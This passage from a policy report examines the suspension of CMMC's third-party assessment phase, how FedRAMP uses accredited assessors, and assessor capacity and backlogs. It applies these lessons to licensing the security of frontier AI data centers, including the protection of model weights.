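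The Cyber AB's most persuasive evidence is an admission that makes it look less competent. It said its self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor and attention to detail" that its practice assessment and then DIBCAC supplied. It thought IT staff were in an awkward position because any fault they report to their managers looks like their own failure. If the body in charge of CMMC assessors could not assess itself properly, a machine shop is unlikely to do better.

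The Cyber AB also argued that small firms can afford certification, since about 80% of C3PAOs are small businesses and have had to pass a DIBCAC assessment against the same 110 requirements. This is less convincing because C3PAOs are mostly computer and security specialists, while Harlow is a metal-cutting business. Even with that expertise, some C3PAO candidates failed the assessment.

Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer who led CMMC in its early years, also defended the program. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026) argued that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard. The Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, took a similar position on the confusion over CUI. It wanted the Pentagon "to improve execution, not to postpone or weaken the requirements", Secureframe reports.

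The pause had support among both assessors and the companies they assess. Redspin, a C3PAO, commended it in *Reforming CMMC RFI* and agreed with the Pentagon that the certification model does not scale to the more than 100,000 companies that need it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, also backed the pause and thought that the shortage of C3PAOs was pushing up their prices. Davies said in September that more than half of respondents supported a pause and some degree of reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*).

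That majority is weak evidence about whether outside assessment works, because the respondents chose to reply and many of them would have had to pay for assessments. Most of the Pentagon's seven questions, as listed by the SBA Office of Advocacy, concern costs and burdens. The Pentagon did not ask companies that had been through a C3PAO assessment what the assessors had found.

### The task force and the program in December 2026

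Davies set up a CMMC Reform Task Force on the day of the suspension and gave it 60 days to review the program. Its members come from offices across the Pentagon, including acquisition, research and legal affairs, according to DefenseScoop. By September they were reading more than 1,100 responses and 10,000 pages of documents, and Davies was already describing changes that went beyond cutting paperwork costs.

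One was a move away from "point-in-time assessments", which record a company's security on the day of a visit. Davies wanted continuous checking that keeps pace with the threat. The other concerned operational technology. CMMC protects data, and Davies complained that it did nothing to help a manufacturer keep production running during an attack. An intruder could delay a missile by stopping Harlow's milling machine, even without stealing any drawings.

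The task force has since outlined short- and medium-term steps to deal with the program's long-standing problems, as Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on October 27. Hive Systems' summary of that article gives the main options. Some would make expectations clearer, through more consistent guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI, and plainer explanations of which systems need protection. Others would take longer:

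- giving companies credit for work they have done under other security frameworks
- changing the deadlines for closing certain gaps
- moving from Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171 to Revision 3
- restarting Phase 2 in a narrower form

The last option, a narrower Phase 2, matters most for a licensing scheme. It would presumably keep outside assessors for companies with the most sensitive information and let the rest assess themselves. The Pentagon would then be conceding that it had tried to certify too many companies, while still holding that some of them need an independent check. But it had not approved any of the options or set a new date when Hive Systems wrote on October 30.

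Overwatch Tools reported on November 23 that Phase 2 was still suspended, so the program enters December 2026 in Phase 1. Congress may still help companies pay for assessments. A Senate defense bill that stalled in July would have created grants of up to $100,000 for small firms and new entrants seeking Level 2 assessments. The total grant budget of $50 million would have covered 500 companies at the maximum amount.

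Some demand for certificates comes from the large contractors that buy from firms like Harlow. In April, L3Harris Missile Solutions told suppliers who receive CUI to prove their certification by July 30 wherever the Pentagon's contract called for it. After the suspension, Elbit Systems of America warned its suppliers that existing third-party requirements might still apply and told them to ask their buyer before cancelling an assessment. Lockheed Martin is less demanding and lets suppliers skip its cyber risk survey if they report a Level 2 assessment, which can be a self-assessment. Large contractors can evidently decide that an outside check is worth having without a government mandate, though not all do.

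### Which reasons apply to a frontier facility

The main reason for the suspension, cost to small firms, hardly applies to the operator of a frontier facility. Even if certifying such a site cost 100 times the SBA's figure for a small contractor, the total would be about $59 million, less than 1% of the price of a $10 billion data center. A government would also have little reason to worry about driving thousands of small suppliers out of the market, because so few companies can build these sites. Requiring licenses for ordinary data centers would bring the problem back, which is a good argument for a high size threshold.

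The number of assessors is also much less of an obstacle when the government has a few dozen sites to assess instead of 120,000 companies, though finding people with the right skills might still be hard.

Only part of the confusion over CUI would carry over to compute licensing. Harlow depends on Pentagon offices to mark its sensitive drawings correctly. An AI developer makes its own model weights and doesn't need a government label to know they are valuable. The regulator would still have to define which files the license covers, but it could do so once, for a handful of companies, instead of relying on thousands of contracting offices.

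Davies's objection to point-in-time assessments applies more strongly to a frontier facility, which adds chips and changes its software all the time, than to Harlow, whose network may look much the same from one year to the next. The Cyber AB found that even in its own small organization, a new device or cloud service could unintentionally change the assessed boundary. A three-year certificate would outlast several generations of models, and by the end the facility might barely resemble the one the assessor saw. CMMC requires a new assessment after a significant change, but a frontier facility could make such changes every month.

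The gap in operational technology is also serious. If a regulator borrowed CMMC's boundary rules, the equipment that controls a data center's power and cooling would get the same light treatment as Harlow's milling machine. An intruder could use that equipment to damage the site, or possibly to reach the networks that hold the weights.

Finally, the Pentagon wanted speed. Duffey said that industry could not build fast enough while "drowning in peacetime paperwork", and an AI company could make much the same complaint. A delay of several months matters a lot to a developer racing its competitors, and a government that sees AI as a strategic contest would probably be sympathetic. Operators of frontier facilities would also be richer and better connected than the machine shops whose complaints helped to stop Phase 2. The Pentagon stopped it with two memos, without amending the CMMC rule. If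 Congress wanted outside assessment of frontier facilities to survive similar pressure, it would have to write the requirement into the licensing statute rather than leave it to officials' discretion.

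## How FedRAMP uses accredited assessors to authorize cloud services

In FedRAMP, the federal program for cloud services, a private assessor tests a service and reports the results, and a government official decides whether to use the service. This differs from CMMC, where a private assessor decides whether a company like Harlow Machining has earned its certificate.

The White House budget office, OMB, set up FedRAMP in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to vet the same cloud service from scratch. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and property for other agencies, runs it. Congress wrote the program into law in December 2022 with the FedRAMP Authorization Act, but let GSA decide whether to use private assessors at all. The Act requires any assessors GSA does use to report foreign ownership or influence every year.

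In 2026, FedRAMP began calling its own approval a "certification" instead of an "authorization". Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that the old word invited confusion with an authorization to operate, which the agency using the service grants. FedRAMP now calls the private assessors "independent assessors" rather than third-party assessment organizations (3PAOs). A government office issues a FedRAMP certification after reviewing a private assessor's work, whereas a CMMC certificate comes directly from a private firm.

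### From sponsor to authorization

Suppose a company called Calder Records stores documents online and wants federal customers. The traditional route to FedRAMP authorization is called Rev5, after the fifth revision of NIST's catalog of security controls. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes the steps.

A cloud company, here called Calder, first needs a sponsor, an agency that wants its service enough to review it. Suppose the Department of Agriculture wants it for food inspection reports. Calder writes a system security plan, as Pentagon contractors do. It then hires an accredited third-party assessment organization (3PAO), which writes a test plan with the department's input and carries out the tests. If the 3PAO finds that three former employees can still log in, it includes this in its report, and Calder adds the fault to a plan of action with a date for fixing it.

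The department reads all four documents, questions Calder and the 3PAO, and weighs the remaining risk. If the risk is acceptable, a department official signs an authorization to operate. The FedRAMP office then reviews the test plan and the report, and Calder fixes any problems the office raises. FedRAMP lists the service as authorized on its public Marketplace only after these steps. By then, two groups of government staff have examined the 3PAO's work, which never happens in an ordinary CMMC assessment.

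Once one agency has authorized a cloud service, another agency, such as the Department of Labor, can use the same documents. It has to sign its own authorization, but it doesn't have to pay for new tests. GAO found that the 24 largest agencies held 1,478 authorizations in April 2023, up from 926 in July 2019. FedRAMP had approved 300 services by April 2023, an average of about five authorizations per service. This reuse is the main economic case for FedRAMP, and it would mostly disappear under a compute license, because a data center would have one regulator.

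Calder still has to scan its systems and report unfixed faults to its customers, and a 3PAO periodically retests them. Under the traditional rules, Calder also needed advance approval for any significant change. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, complained in 2023 that approval took 4 to 12 months. Large changes are routine at a frontier facility, so a rule like this would either stop work there or push the operator to argue that its changes were not significant.

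Until 2024, a company without a sponsor could apply to the Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA. The board itself reviewed the service and issued a provisional authorization. The government closed this path before it had a replacement, and the House Oversight Committee (2024) complained that this had created a bottleneck.

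### Low, Moderate and High

The controls Calder has to meet depend on how much harm an agency would suffer if someone stole, altered or blocked access to its information. There are three levels, which FedRAMP now calls classes:

| Older name | Class since 2026 | Expected harm | Share of agency authorizations, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | B | Limited | 7% |
| Moderate | C | Serious | 76% |
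| High | D | Severe or catastrophic | 17% |

The High level is typical for police, emergency, financial and health systems. FedRAMP has also added Class A, an entry level for companies that plan to move to a higher class later.

A licensing regulator could borrow FedRAMP's idea of levels but would need different criteria for assigning them. FedRAMP's levels measure how much harm a compromise of an organization's information would do to its operations, its assets, and individuals. The theft of a model's weights could count as minor under these criteria if it left every agency's files untouched, even if someone later used the stolen model to help attack a power grid.

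### How an assessor earns its accreditation

A2LA, a private accreditation body in Maryland, accredits third-party assessment organizations (3PAOs). It lists the FedRAMP program under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection organizations. CMMC also adopted this standard.

In A2LA's general procedure, the applicant submits its documents. A2LA then proposes one or more assessors and sends their biographies so the applicant can spot conflicts of interest. The assessors read the applicant's procedures, interview its staff and watch them carry out tests. They write up any failings, which the applicant must correct. A separate council then decides whether to accredit the applicant. A well-prepared applicant can finish in three to six months.

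Other accreditation bodies check A2LA in turn. Their representatives visit for a week or more, assess it against ISO/IEC 17011 and watch its assessors at work. The Cyber AB has said it is still seeking this kind of recognition, so the system that accredits FedRAMP's assessors is more established.

A 3PAO also needs recognition from FedRAMP, which can withdraw it if the 3PAO does too few assessments. The minimum is two every two years, according to Elevate Consult, a compliance consultancy.

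Accreditation has not made 3PAOs consistent. GAO sent questions to 13 cloud providers, and two said that 3PAOs interpreted the requirements differently, which could raise a company's costs significantly. Two said that some 3PAOs did not fully understand the process. The sample is too small to show how common these problems were, but FedRAMP evidently took them seriously. In August 2023 it issued updated mandatory training for assessors and planned to start checking that autumn whether 3PAOs were using qualified people.

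### Cost, time and the queue before 2025

There are no good figures for what an authorization costs. Eight of the 13 providers in GAO's study estimated their costs for 2020 to 2022, with figures ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million. One reported about $367,000 for its 3PAO alone. Another, a small business, reported $3 million, but that included staff, contractors and rebuilding its systems. Agencies' own costs were mostly between $69,000 and $400,000 per service, though one reached $706,000.

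The 3PAO's bill of $367,000 is more than three times the Pentagon's estimate for a small firm's C3PAO assessment. A cloud service is usually a much larger system to test than a machine shop's network.

Slow authorization was the more serious problem. In its review of the 2025 fiscal year, FedRAMP (2025) wrote that it had begun the year, in October 2024, as "a program operating in crisis." It had approved just over 350 services in 13 years, or about 27 a year. Nearly 90 were waiting, and FedRAMP planned to finish 50 in the coming year. The final review alone took more than a year and sometimes close to two. A new applicant could expect the whole process to take two to three years, if it found a sponsor.

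Many cloud providers did not find an agency to sponsor their authorization. Agencies told providers that they wanted a service but didn't want to pay for the review. Officials at five of the six agencies GAO questioned said they lacked the money, staff or time to sponsor an authorization.

Most of this delay came after the private assessor had finished. Adding 3PAOs would have given the same few officials more reports to read. A compute licensing system that divided the work the same way would be vulnerable to the same delay, although a regulator overseeing a few dozen sites would have far fewer reports to review.

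FedRAMP cleared its backlog of authorization packages in 2025. From December 2024 it assigned nearly all its staff to the backlog. Its board also made the review easier by letting reviewers check whether agencies had the information to judge the risk themselves, rather than try to remove all risk. By June 2025, FedRAMP (2025) was reporting 30 days or less from submission to authorization.

The fiscal year ended with 144 authorizations, 131 of them under Rev5. Much of this was backlog, since nearly 90 services were already waiting when the year began. Demand also rose, and by July FedRAMP had received 69 new Rev5 packages, more than the previous full-year record of 67.

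### Automated evidence and no sponsor

GSA announced a new route, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. Under Rev5, Calder writes a paragraph about how it removes former employees' accounts, and the 3PAO checks whether the paragraph is true. Under 20x, Calder writes software that compares its live accounts with its staff list and records the result. FedRAMP says Rev5 involves a one-time review "of filed paperwork", while evidence under 20x always reflects the service's current state.

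Key Security Indicators are the outcomes FedRAMP wants. Under FedRAMP's instructions for the first pilot, a company marked each check as true, false or partial and attached its evidence. It had to supply the results in a version for people to read and a machine-readable version that agencies could eventually load into their own tools. A 3PAO added a summary of how it had assessed the results.

Calder no longer needs a sponsor because it can apply directly to the FedRAMP office, which removes one of the worst obstacles under Rev5. Without a sponsor, no agency has studied the service before FedRAMP certifies it, so more depends on the 3PAO and on FedRAMP's own reviewers. An agency still has to authorize its own use afterward.

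The rule on changes is also looser. Calder once had to wait for permission to make a significant change, but now it can make the change and notify its customers. FedRAMP has started to extend this rule to Rev5. Notification would suit a frontier facility much better than a 12-month wait, but a regulator that adopted it would need the power to stop a dangerous change quickly and staff to review the notices.

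In the first pilot, for Low services, FedRAMP received 26 packages by September 2025 and authorized 13 services before the fiscal year ended. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* says that the submissions ranged from excellent to "terribly confusing". MeriTalk reported that Pete Waterman, the program's director, took the blame for inviting so many and said that "too many of them were not good enough". The second pilot, for Moderate services, was open only to selected groups and drew 14 qualifying submissions. Its first authorizations came on March 6, 2026.

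FedRAMP opened 20x to everyone in the summer of 2026. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) set August 3 as the opening date for Class A and August 31 for Classes B and C. The first company to earn a Class C certification under the full rules was Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. According to Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, the new route had produced these certifications by November 3:

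| Class | Full certifications | Pilot certifications |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | None |
| B | None | 12 |
| C | 1 | About 14 |
| D | None | None |

Nearly 100 more products had started the process. The pilot certifications include OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government, and an Anthropic product is among those in progress.

20x has produced about 34 certifications in 19 months, while Rev5 produced 131 in a single year. FedRAMP's output jumped because it cleared the old queue and reviewed less deeply, not because of 20x. It is too early to tell whether automation can sustain the higher output.

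The new route is also untested at Class D, the level closest to what a frontier facility would need. FedRAMP published draft Class D requirements in October 2026 and has planned a pilot for the fiscal year that began that month. If it keeps to its timetable, it has a little over two years to make the new route work at this level. It will take no new Rev5 applications after June 11, 2027, and it plans to end existing Rev5 authorizations by December 31, 2028, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*.

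### What is left for the private assessor

Automation has not replaced the 3PAO. 360 Advanced (2026), a cybersecurity firm, was the independent assessor for Perplexity's certification. From January 2027, companies must include every Key Security Indicator in a yearly independent assessment, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity's Platform as Class C Certified* (2026). CMMC assessors visit only once every three years.

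In its guidance to assessors, FedRAMP now prefers data to descriptions where data can answer the question. An assessor would look at the automated results for all of Calder's accounts, where it might once have examined a sample of 20. FedRAMP also tells assessors to ask engineers how the system could fail and then test the answers. An automated check finds only what its programmer thought to look for, so someone still has to ask whether Calder's staff list leaves out contractors.

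Class A has lighter requirements, and a company can enter with an outside assessment it already has, such as a recent readiness report from the older process. FedRAMP (2026) presents this as a way for companies to spend more on assurance as agencies' interest grows. This approach is sensible for a small company with no customers yet, but a regulator would have little reason to offer it to a site that already holds valuable model weights.

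### Faster review with fewer staff

FedRAMP sped up while its budget and staff shrank. During fiscal 2025, its budget fell from $22 million to $11 million and it lost about 50 people, leaving 28, according to Nextgov's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025). Its allocation for 2026 was $10 million.

Former employees and contractors told the news organization ProPublica that the program had become little more than a rubber stamp for industry. GSA replied that it had strengthened oversight, and that FedRAMP's job is to check whether providers have supplied "sufficient information and materials to be adequate for agency use". A reviewer can confirm that Calder has explained its encryption without knowing whether the encryption works. OMB's 2024 policy described a larger job. It expected FedRAMP to have enough expertise to examine what cloud companies say about their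 security and confirm whether it is true, as ProPublica pointed out in a later article.

FedRAMP's main defense is that agencies should judge risk because they know what they are using a service for. That is right in principle, but most of the agencies GAO questioned said they lacked the resources for a review, and some agencies never sponsor a service and rely on other departments' work. If FedRAMP leaves the hard questions to agencies and agencies assume FedRAMP has answered them, only the private assessor has examined the service closely.

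The program's other defense is that the old reviews were slow and still did not ensure security. FedRAMP says its requirements also pushed companies to build separate government versions of their products that were more expensive and lower in quality. After a long review, FedRAMP authorized Microsoft's GCC High in late 2024 even though its reviewers still had serious doubts.

In 2025, FedRAMP's messages about an emergency government directive "systematically failed to reach" cloud providers whose services had already passed the full paper review, because the companies kept their inboxes and ticketing systems poorly. FedRAMP responded with new rules and regular tests of whether companies answer, which it describes in a notice about the July results (FedRAMP, 2026). A small government staff can evidently run a simple test that catches a problem years of document review missed, though testing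 an inbox is much easier than testing how a company protects its encryption keys.

The claim that FedRAMP now reviews services less thoroughly is therefore plausible but unproven. FedRAMP does not appear to have published the best evidence, which would be a comparison of the faults found later in services it approved quickly and in those it approved slowly. But there are fewer reviewers than before and their task is narrower, so they probably miss some faults that their predecessors would have found.

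FedRAMP kept its legal mandate under the 2022 Act but still lost half its budget and most of its staff. If Congress wanted government officials to make informed decisions about frontier facilities, it would have to write the requirement into law and also secure funding for those officials, perhaps through license fees.

### What a FedRAMP certification covers at an AI data center

Amazon, Microsoft and Google already have FedRAMP approval for many cloud services, and they would have good reason to ask a licensing regulator to accept that approval as proof of security.

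A FedRAMP certification covers a particular cloud service, not a company or a building. The law limits the program to services that process unclassified information for agencies. FedRAMP's 2025 guidance on scope narrows each assessment to whatever can directly affect customers' information.

Suppose a campus has one hall for a government cloud service and another where an AI developer trains its next model. A FedRAMP assessor would examine the first hall's servers, network, administrator accounts and physical access to the machines. The assessor could ignore the second hall, which holds no agency data, unless someone could reach the government service from there. Any guards, gates or login system that the halls share would be in scope, because a failure in any of them could expose agency data.

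FedRAMP certification of an AI product doesn't necessarily protect the model's weights from theft. When an agency uses ChatGPT, the servers running the model are in FedRAMP's scope because someone who tampered with them could read or change the agency's information. The same weights may also be stored on a research cluster that no agency uses. That copy is out of scope, even though a thief who took it would have the full weights.

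A cloud provider's certification also does not cover the parts of the system that the customer manages. In the most basic kind of cloud service, the provider manages the buildings, servers and network, while the customer supplies the operating system and everything that runs on it. If an AI developer rents a cluster this way, the provider's certification does not show whether the developer has closed its former employees' accounts.

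The assessed version of a cloud service may not be the one the developer uses. Nearly every service that FedRAMP authorized in fiscal 2023 and 2024 was a government version separate from the commercial product. FedRAMP wants 20x to bring in ordinary commercial services, which would make its certifications more relevant to a private AI company. Training clusters would still fall outside its scope unless they could affect an agency's information.

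A licensing regulator could reasonably accept recent FedRAMP evidence for the shared gates, guards and login systems. For the rest of the site, the regulator would have to draw a new assessment boundary around every copy of the model weights, including partially trained ones, and order new tests inside it.

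## Assessor capacity and certification backlogs

Someone has to carry out such tests, and a shortage of assessors was one of the Pentagon's reasons for suspending CMMC's third-party phase.

The capacity of a certification program is the number of assessments it can complete in a year. In CMMC, each assessment needs an authorized firm (a C3PAO), a qualified lead assessor, and a company ready to be assessed. Whichever is scarcest limits the total. Suppose the C3PAOs in one state employ 20 lead assessors who can each finish 10 assessments a year, and 60 local manufacturers are ready. The assessors could complete 200 assessments but will only complete 60, and hiring more assessors won't help. If 500 manufacturers were ready, 300 would have to wait, and hiring would help a lot.

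People in the industry disagree about whether, before the suspension, CMMC had too few assessors or too few contractors ready for assessment. A licensing regulator would want to know which, because the first problem calls for training more assessors and the second for giving operators more time to prepare.

### Assessors and firms before the suspension

According to figures the Pentagon gave GAO, there were 92 authorized C3PAOs in December 2025 and 28 more awaiting authorization. Of those 28, 14 had passed DIBCAC's assessment of their own security and were waiting for the Cyber AB to authorize them, while the other 14 were still waiting for DIBCAC. There were 633 certified assessors, of whom 290 were qualified to lead an assessment.

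The Small Business Administration's July 2026 figure of "100 approved assessors" is roughly the number of firms. By then there were 110 firms and more than 1,000 individual assessors, according to The Cyber AB's *Statement on the Department of War's Suspension of CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026).

Lead assessors are the hardest to add quickly, because a lead needs at least five years of experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or auditing, along with an advanced professional qualification, and a training course can't shorten any of that. Still, there were 452 leads by February 2026, according to Elevate's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors* (2026), which reproduces counts from one of the Cyber AB's monthly public meetings. That would be a rise of more than 50% in two months, so the Pentagon and the Cyber AB may have been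 counting leads differently.

Officials told GAO that they had no documented plan for a shortfall because they couldn't control private firms' capacity and hadn't known they were supposed to document such risks. GAO replied that lack of control is a reason to have a plan, and that under the Pentagon's own risk guide, programs are supposed to prepare for risks they can't control.

The officials were counting on waivers, but the January 2025 memo allowing waivers advises against them for work restricted to cleared contractors (companies approved to handle classified information). These contractors' suppliers would have needed certificates no matter how long the queue was, so waivers were least useful for some of the most sensitive work. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to document and plan for these risks, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

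### Why the supply grew slowly

A new assessor must first train and pass an exam to become a certified professional, a junior role on an assessment team, and then qualify as an assessor. Both roles require a Tier 3 background investigation, a government check that takes several months. The Cyber AB (2026) called these investigations a "bottleneck" and asked the Pentagon to accept commercial checks instead. It noted that contractors' own staff handle CUI every day without a Tier 3 investigation, and that FedRAMP doesn't require one for assessors of Low and Moderate services. In January 2026 the Cyber AB also warned that a lapse in government funding would delay the investigations, according to Summit 7's *Monthly Cyber AB Town Hall Recap January*.

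Firms have their own queue, because DIBCAC must assess each one before authorization. Elevate's February list has 547 applicants for C3PAO status and only 98 authorized firms. Between December and July, the Cyber AB authorized two or three firms a month. At that rate, getting through all the applicants would take more than 17 years, although many of them have probably lost interest or would fail. Assessment capacity can also grow without new firms, because an authorized C3PAO can hire more assessors. In February there were fewer than eight certified assessors per firm.

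The more basic problem was that the Pentagon kept postponing the requirement that would have created demand for assessors. It expected to have its first 73 assessors ready by Labor Day 2020, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. Then it redesigned the program, and DIBCAC's assessments of would-be C3PAOs stopped for a time, as Defense Daily's *Assessments To Certify CMMC Third Party Auditors Likely To Resume* reported. Three years of rulemaking followed. A firm that had trained assessors in 2020 therefore spent years paying for their credentials and its own secure network while no customer was required to hire it. By February 2025 there were still only 314 certified assessors, according to *Cyber AB Monthly Data* (2025) from ISI, a company that helps contractors comply with security rules.

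The 2026 suspension has put these firms in the same position again. The Cyber AB told the Pentagon that the firms could not survive another long break unless certificates kept their value and assessments continued in the meantime. The law firm Skadden expects a backlog if the requirement returns (*DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II*, 2026). The backlog would be worse if assessors had found other work by then. Moving to Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171 would also slow certification, because updating the training and exams could take up to a year.

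### How long 80,000 certifications would take

Nobody has a firm count of the companies that need a Level 2 certificate. Perezdiaz Federal (2026), a C3PAO authorized in February, puts the number above 80,000, while CyberSheath has used an estimate of 118,000. The table is based on the lower figure and four assessment rates.

| Assumption | Assessments a year | Years to reach 80,000 companies | Companies certified at any one time |
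|---|---|---|---|
| 290 lead assessors complete 10 each a year | 2,900 | 28 | 8,700 |
| Assessors work at ISI's stated capacity of 1,496 a month | 17,952 | 4.5 | 53,856 |
| Output stays at February 2026's level of 125 a month | 1,500 | 53 | 4,500 |
| Output stays at spring 2026's level of about 260 a month | 3,120 | 26 | 9,360 |

The last column accounts for certificates expiring after three years. A program that completes 2,900 assessments a year can keep only 8,700 companies certified, since from the fourth year all of its assessors are busy with renewals. Keeping 80,000 companies certified takes about 26,700 assessments a year, so the backlog would never clear at any of these rates, even ISI's.

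The figures of 1,496 and 125 come from ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck Coming* (2026), which cites the Cyber AB's February meeting. The 125 is consistent with the Cyber AB's own counts. Elevate lists 932 certificates in February (896 final and 36 conditional). Subtracting 125 leaves 807 for the previous month, and Summit 7 reported a total of "over 800" in January.

The figure of 1,496 assessments a month is much more doubtful. It isn't among the counts Elevate reproduced, and it is exactly twice the 748 certified assessors on that list, so ISI probably assumed that each assessor could complete two assessments a month. But CMMC requires at least three assessors for every assessment, so 748 people make up about 249 teams, and each team would have to complete six assessments a month. A team would have to check all 110 requirements at a new company every three or four working days, with no gaps between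 clients.

A better estimate comes from how long assessments stay open. If assessments start and finish at a steady rate, their average duration equals the number in progress divided by the number completed each month. In February, 110 were in progress and 125 were completed, so the average was 0.88 months, or a little under four weeks. If each assessment occupied three people throughout, 249 teams could complete about 280 a month, or 3,400 a year. This estimate is cautious because assessors can work on something else while a company looks for missing documents, and one person can review quality for several teams. The real capacity was probably somewhat above 280 a month and far below 1,496.

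### Whether assessors or contractors were the bottleneck

MeriTalk reported that Davies, who ordered the suspension, blamed "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity". Others had been making the same case since the spring. Host's *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (2026) reported long waits for assessments and cited an IT executive's estimate that about 1% of the 100,000 companies that needed a Level 2 certificate had one. George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) called assessor capacity a root cause of the delay and warned that companies that were ready could still fail to find an assessor in time.

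The opposing view is that assessors were waiting for contractors. *CMMC Phase 2 Suspended with 60 Day Review. What Happens Next?* (2026), by Summit 7, a company that builds secure systems for contractors, calls the shortage a myth. Summit 7 counted enough assessors in April for about 255 teams, and says that many companies fail the first checks before an assessment can begin. ISI calculates that assessors were working at 8% of capacity in February. Both companies sell help preparing for assessments, so they benefit if contractors believe that poor preparation is the problem.

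The Cyber AB's counts mostly support the second view, at least for early 2026:

| Month | Certified assessors | Assessments in progress | Assessors per open assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 345 | 99 | 3.5 |
| July 2025 | 455 | 87 | 5.2 |
| February 2026 | 748 | 110 | 6.8 |

In April 2025 there were barely enough assessors to put three on each open assessment. Their number then more than doubled in ten months while the number of open assessments hardly changed. If assessors had been the main constraint, the new ones would have started new assessments. Even if every open assessment in February had occupied three assessors full time, only 330 people, or 44% of the total, would have been busy. That is much higher than ISI's 8%, but it still leaves more than half of the assessors free.

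The total number of certificates rose from 1,074 at the end of March, according to Secureframe, to nearly 2,000 in mid-July. That is about 260 a month, twice February's rate, while the number of assessors grew by roughly a third, so assessors could evidently have taken on more work in February.

This doesn't prove that contractors were unready, because many may have been ready but unwilling to pay for a certificate that few contracts required yet. Demand then picked up as November approached and large contractors began to set their own deadlines. By July 2025, 269 of the 277 completed assessments had been successful, but companies that expect to fail usually put off their assessments, so the count largely excludes unready contractors.

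The reports of long waits could also be true. Some certified assessors may have other jobs, or may spend most of the week on practice assessments, which ISI says take up much of assessors' time. Well-known C3PAOs may also have had queues while newer ones had none.

Companies were the bottleneck in early 2026, but the shortage of assessors would probably have become real soon after the third-party phase began, and officials had good reason to expect it. Summit 7 says that about 2,300 contracts were due to require C3PAO assessments during that phase, and that nobody can tell how many subcontractors the requirement would have reached. February's assessors could manage 3,400 assessments a year, which would have been enough if each contract brought in one uncertified company but would have left a queue of almost seven years if each brought in ten. The program was due to cover all the relevant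 contracts by the end of 2028, when it would have needed 26,700 assessments a year.

The Cyber AB's forecast that it would have enough assessors by then was plausible but optimistic. The number of assessors grew about 2.4-fold between February 2025 and February 2026. Two more years of such growth from the 1,100 it reported in August would produce about 6,300, and the program needs around 5,900 at the cautious rate estimated above. But exponential growth is hard to sustain. In July 2025 ISI based its projections on growth of 17% a month, which would have meant about 1,370 assessors by the following February, when there were actually 748.

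### How many frontier facilities there are

The numbers are far smaller for a compute license, though they depend on the threshold the regulator sets. The best public count comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large AI data centers through satellite images and permits. Globaïa's *The Build-out*, a map based on Epoch AI's data, shows 86 sites. Only three are in China, because less information about construction there is public. The data include sites still under construction, so a US regulator would start with fewer than 86.

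A high threshold would greatly reduce the number of licenses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported that 13 large American sites held about 15% of the world's AI computing power when the database launched. A threshold that covered only sites like those might produce one or two dozen licenses, while a lower one could easily produce more than 80 as construction continues. Forty licenses is a reasonable working number.

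The number of sites to assess also depends on how a site is defined. Epoch AI's *Data centers* treats a group of buildings as one data center if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometers, and have the same operator or hardware owner, even if they are on different networks. A regulator could issue one license for the whole group, but assessors would still have to inspect the doors, guards and network connections of every building.

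Sites outnumber operators, and 40 sites might belong to 10 or 20 companies. The five largest owners of AI computing power are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, according to a summary of Epoch AI's figures by the technology site Tech Jack Solutions. But most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. An assessment of one site may therefore involve a cloud company that controls the building and a developer that controls the model weights, and both would have to be ready at the same time.

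### How many people it would take to assess them

If a team of 8 spends 12 weeks on each of 40 sites, each assessment takes 96 person-weeks, at least eight times the estimate above for a typical CMMC assessment, and all 40 take 3,840 person-weeks. If each assessor has 40 weeks a year for assessments after leave and training, the regulator needs 96 full-time assessors to assess every site once a year, or 32 to assess every site once every three years.

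Nobody has yet run such an assessment, so the team size and duration are guesses. The table shows how the answer changes with other guesses, but keeps the duration at 12 weeks.

| Sites and team | Person-weeks for one round | Staff for yearly assessment | Staff for assessment every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 sites, team of 8 | 1,248 | 31 | 10 |
| 40 sites, team of 8 | 3,840 | 96 | 32 |
| 86 sites, team of 8 | 8,256 | 206 | 69 |
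| 40 sites, team of 20 | 9,600 | 240 | 80 |
| 86 sites, team of 20 | 20,640 | 516 | 172 |

Even the largest number, 516, is less than half the number of assessors that CMMC had by August 2026.

A company with four sites probably uses the same login system and rules for hiring and dismissing staff at all of them, so assessors could check these once per company. If company-wide systems took up a third of each assessment and 10 companies ran the 40 sites, the total work would fall from 3,840 person-weeks to 2,880. The regulator would then need 72 people for yearly assessments instead of 96.

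Constant construction would increase assessors' work. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that others take up to about 3.6 years. An operator can start using the first building while contractors are still building the next, so a site may open with one hall and have five by its first renewal.

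CMMC's requirement for a full reassessment after every significant change would be unworkable for compute licensing. If each frontier facility made one significant change a quarter, the regulator would need 384 assessors for 40 sites. Assessors would be at each site for 48 weeks of the year, and each assessment would be out of date almost as soon as they finished it.

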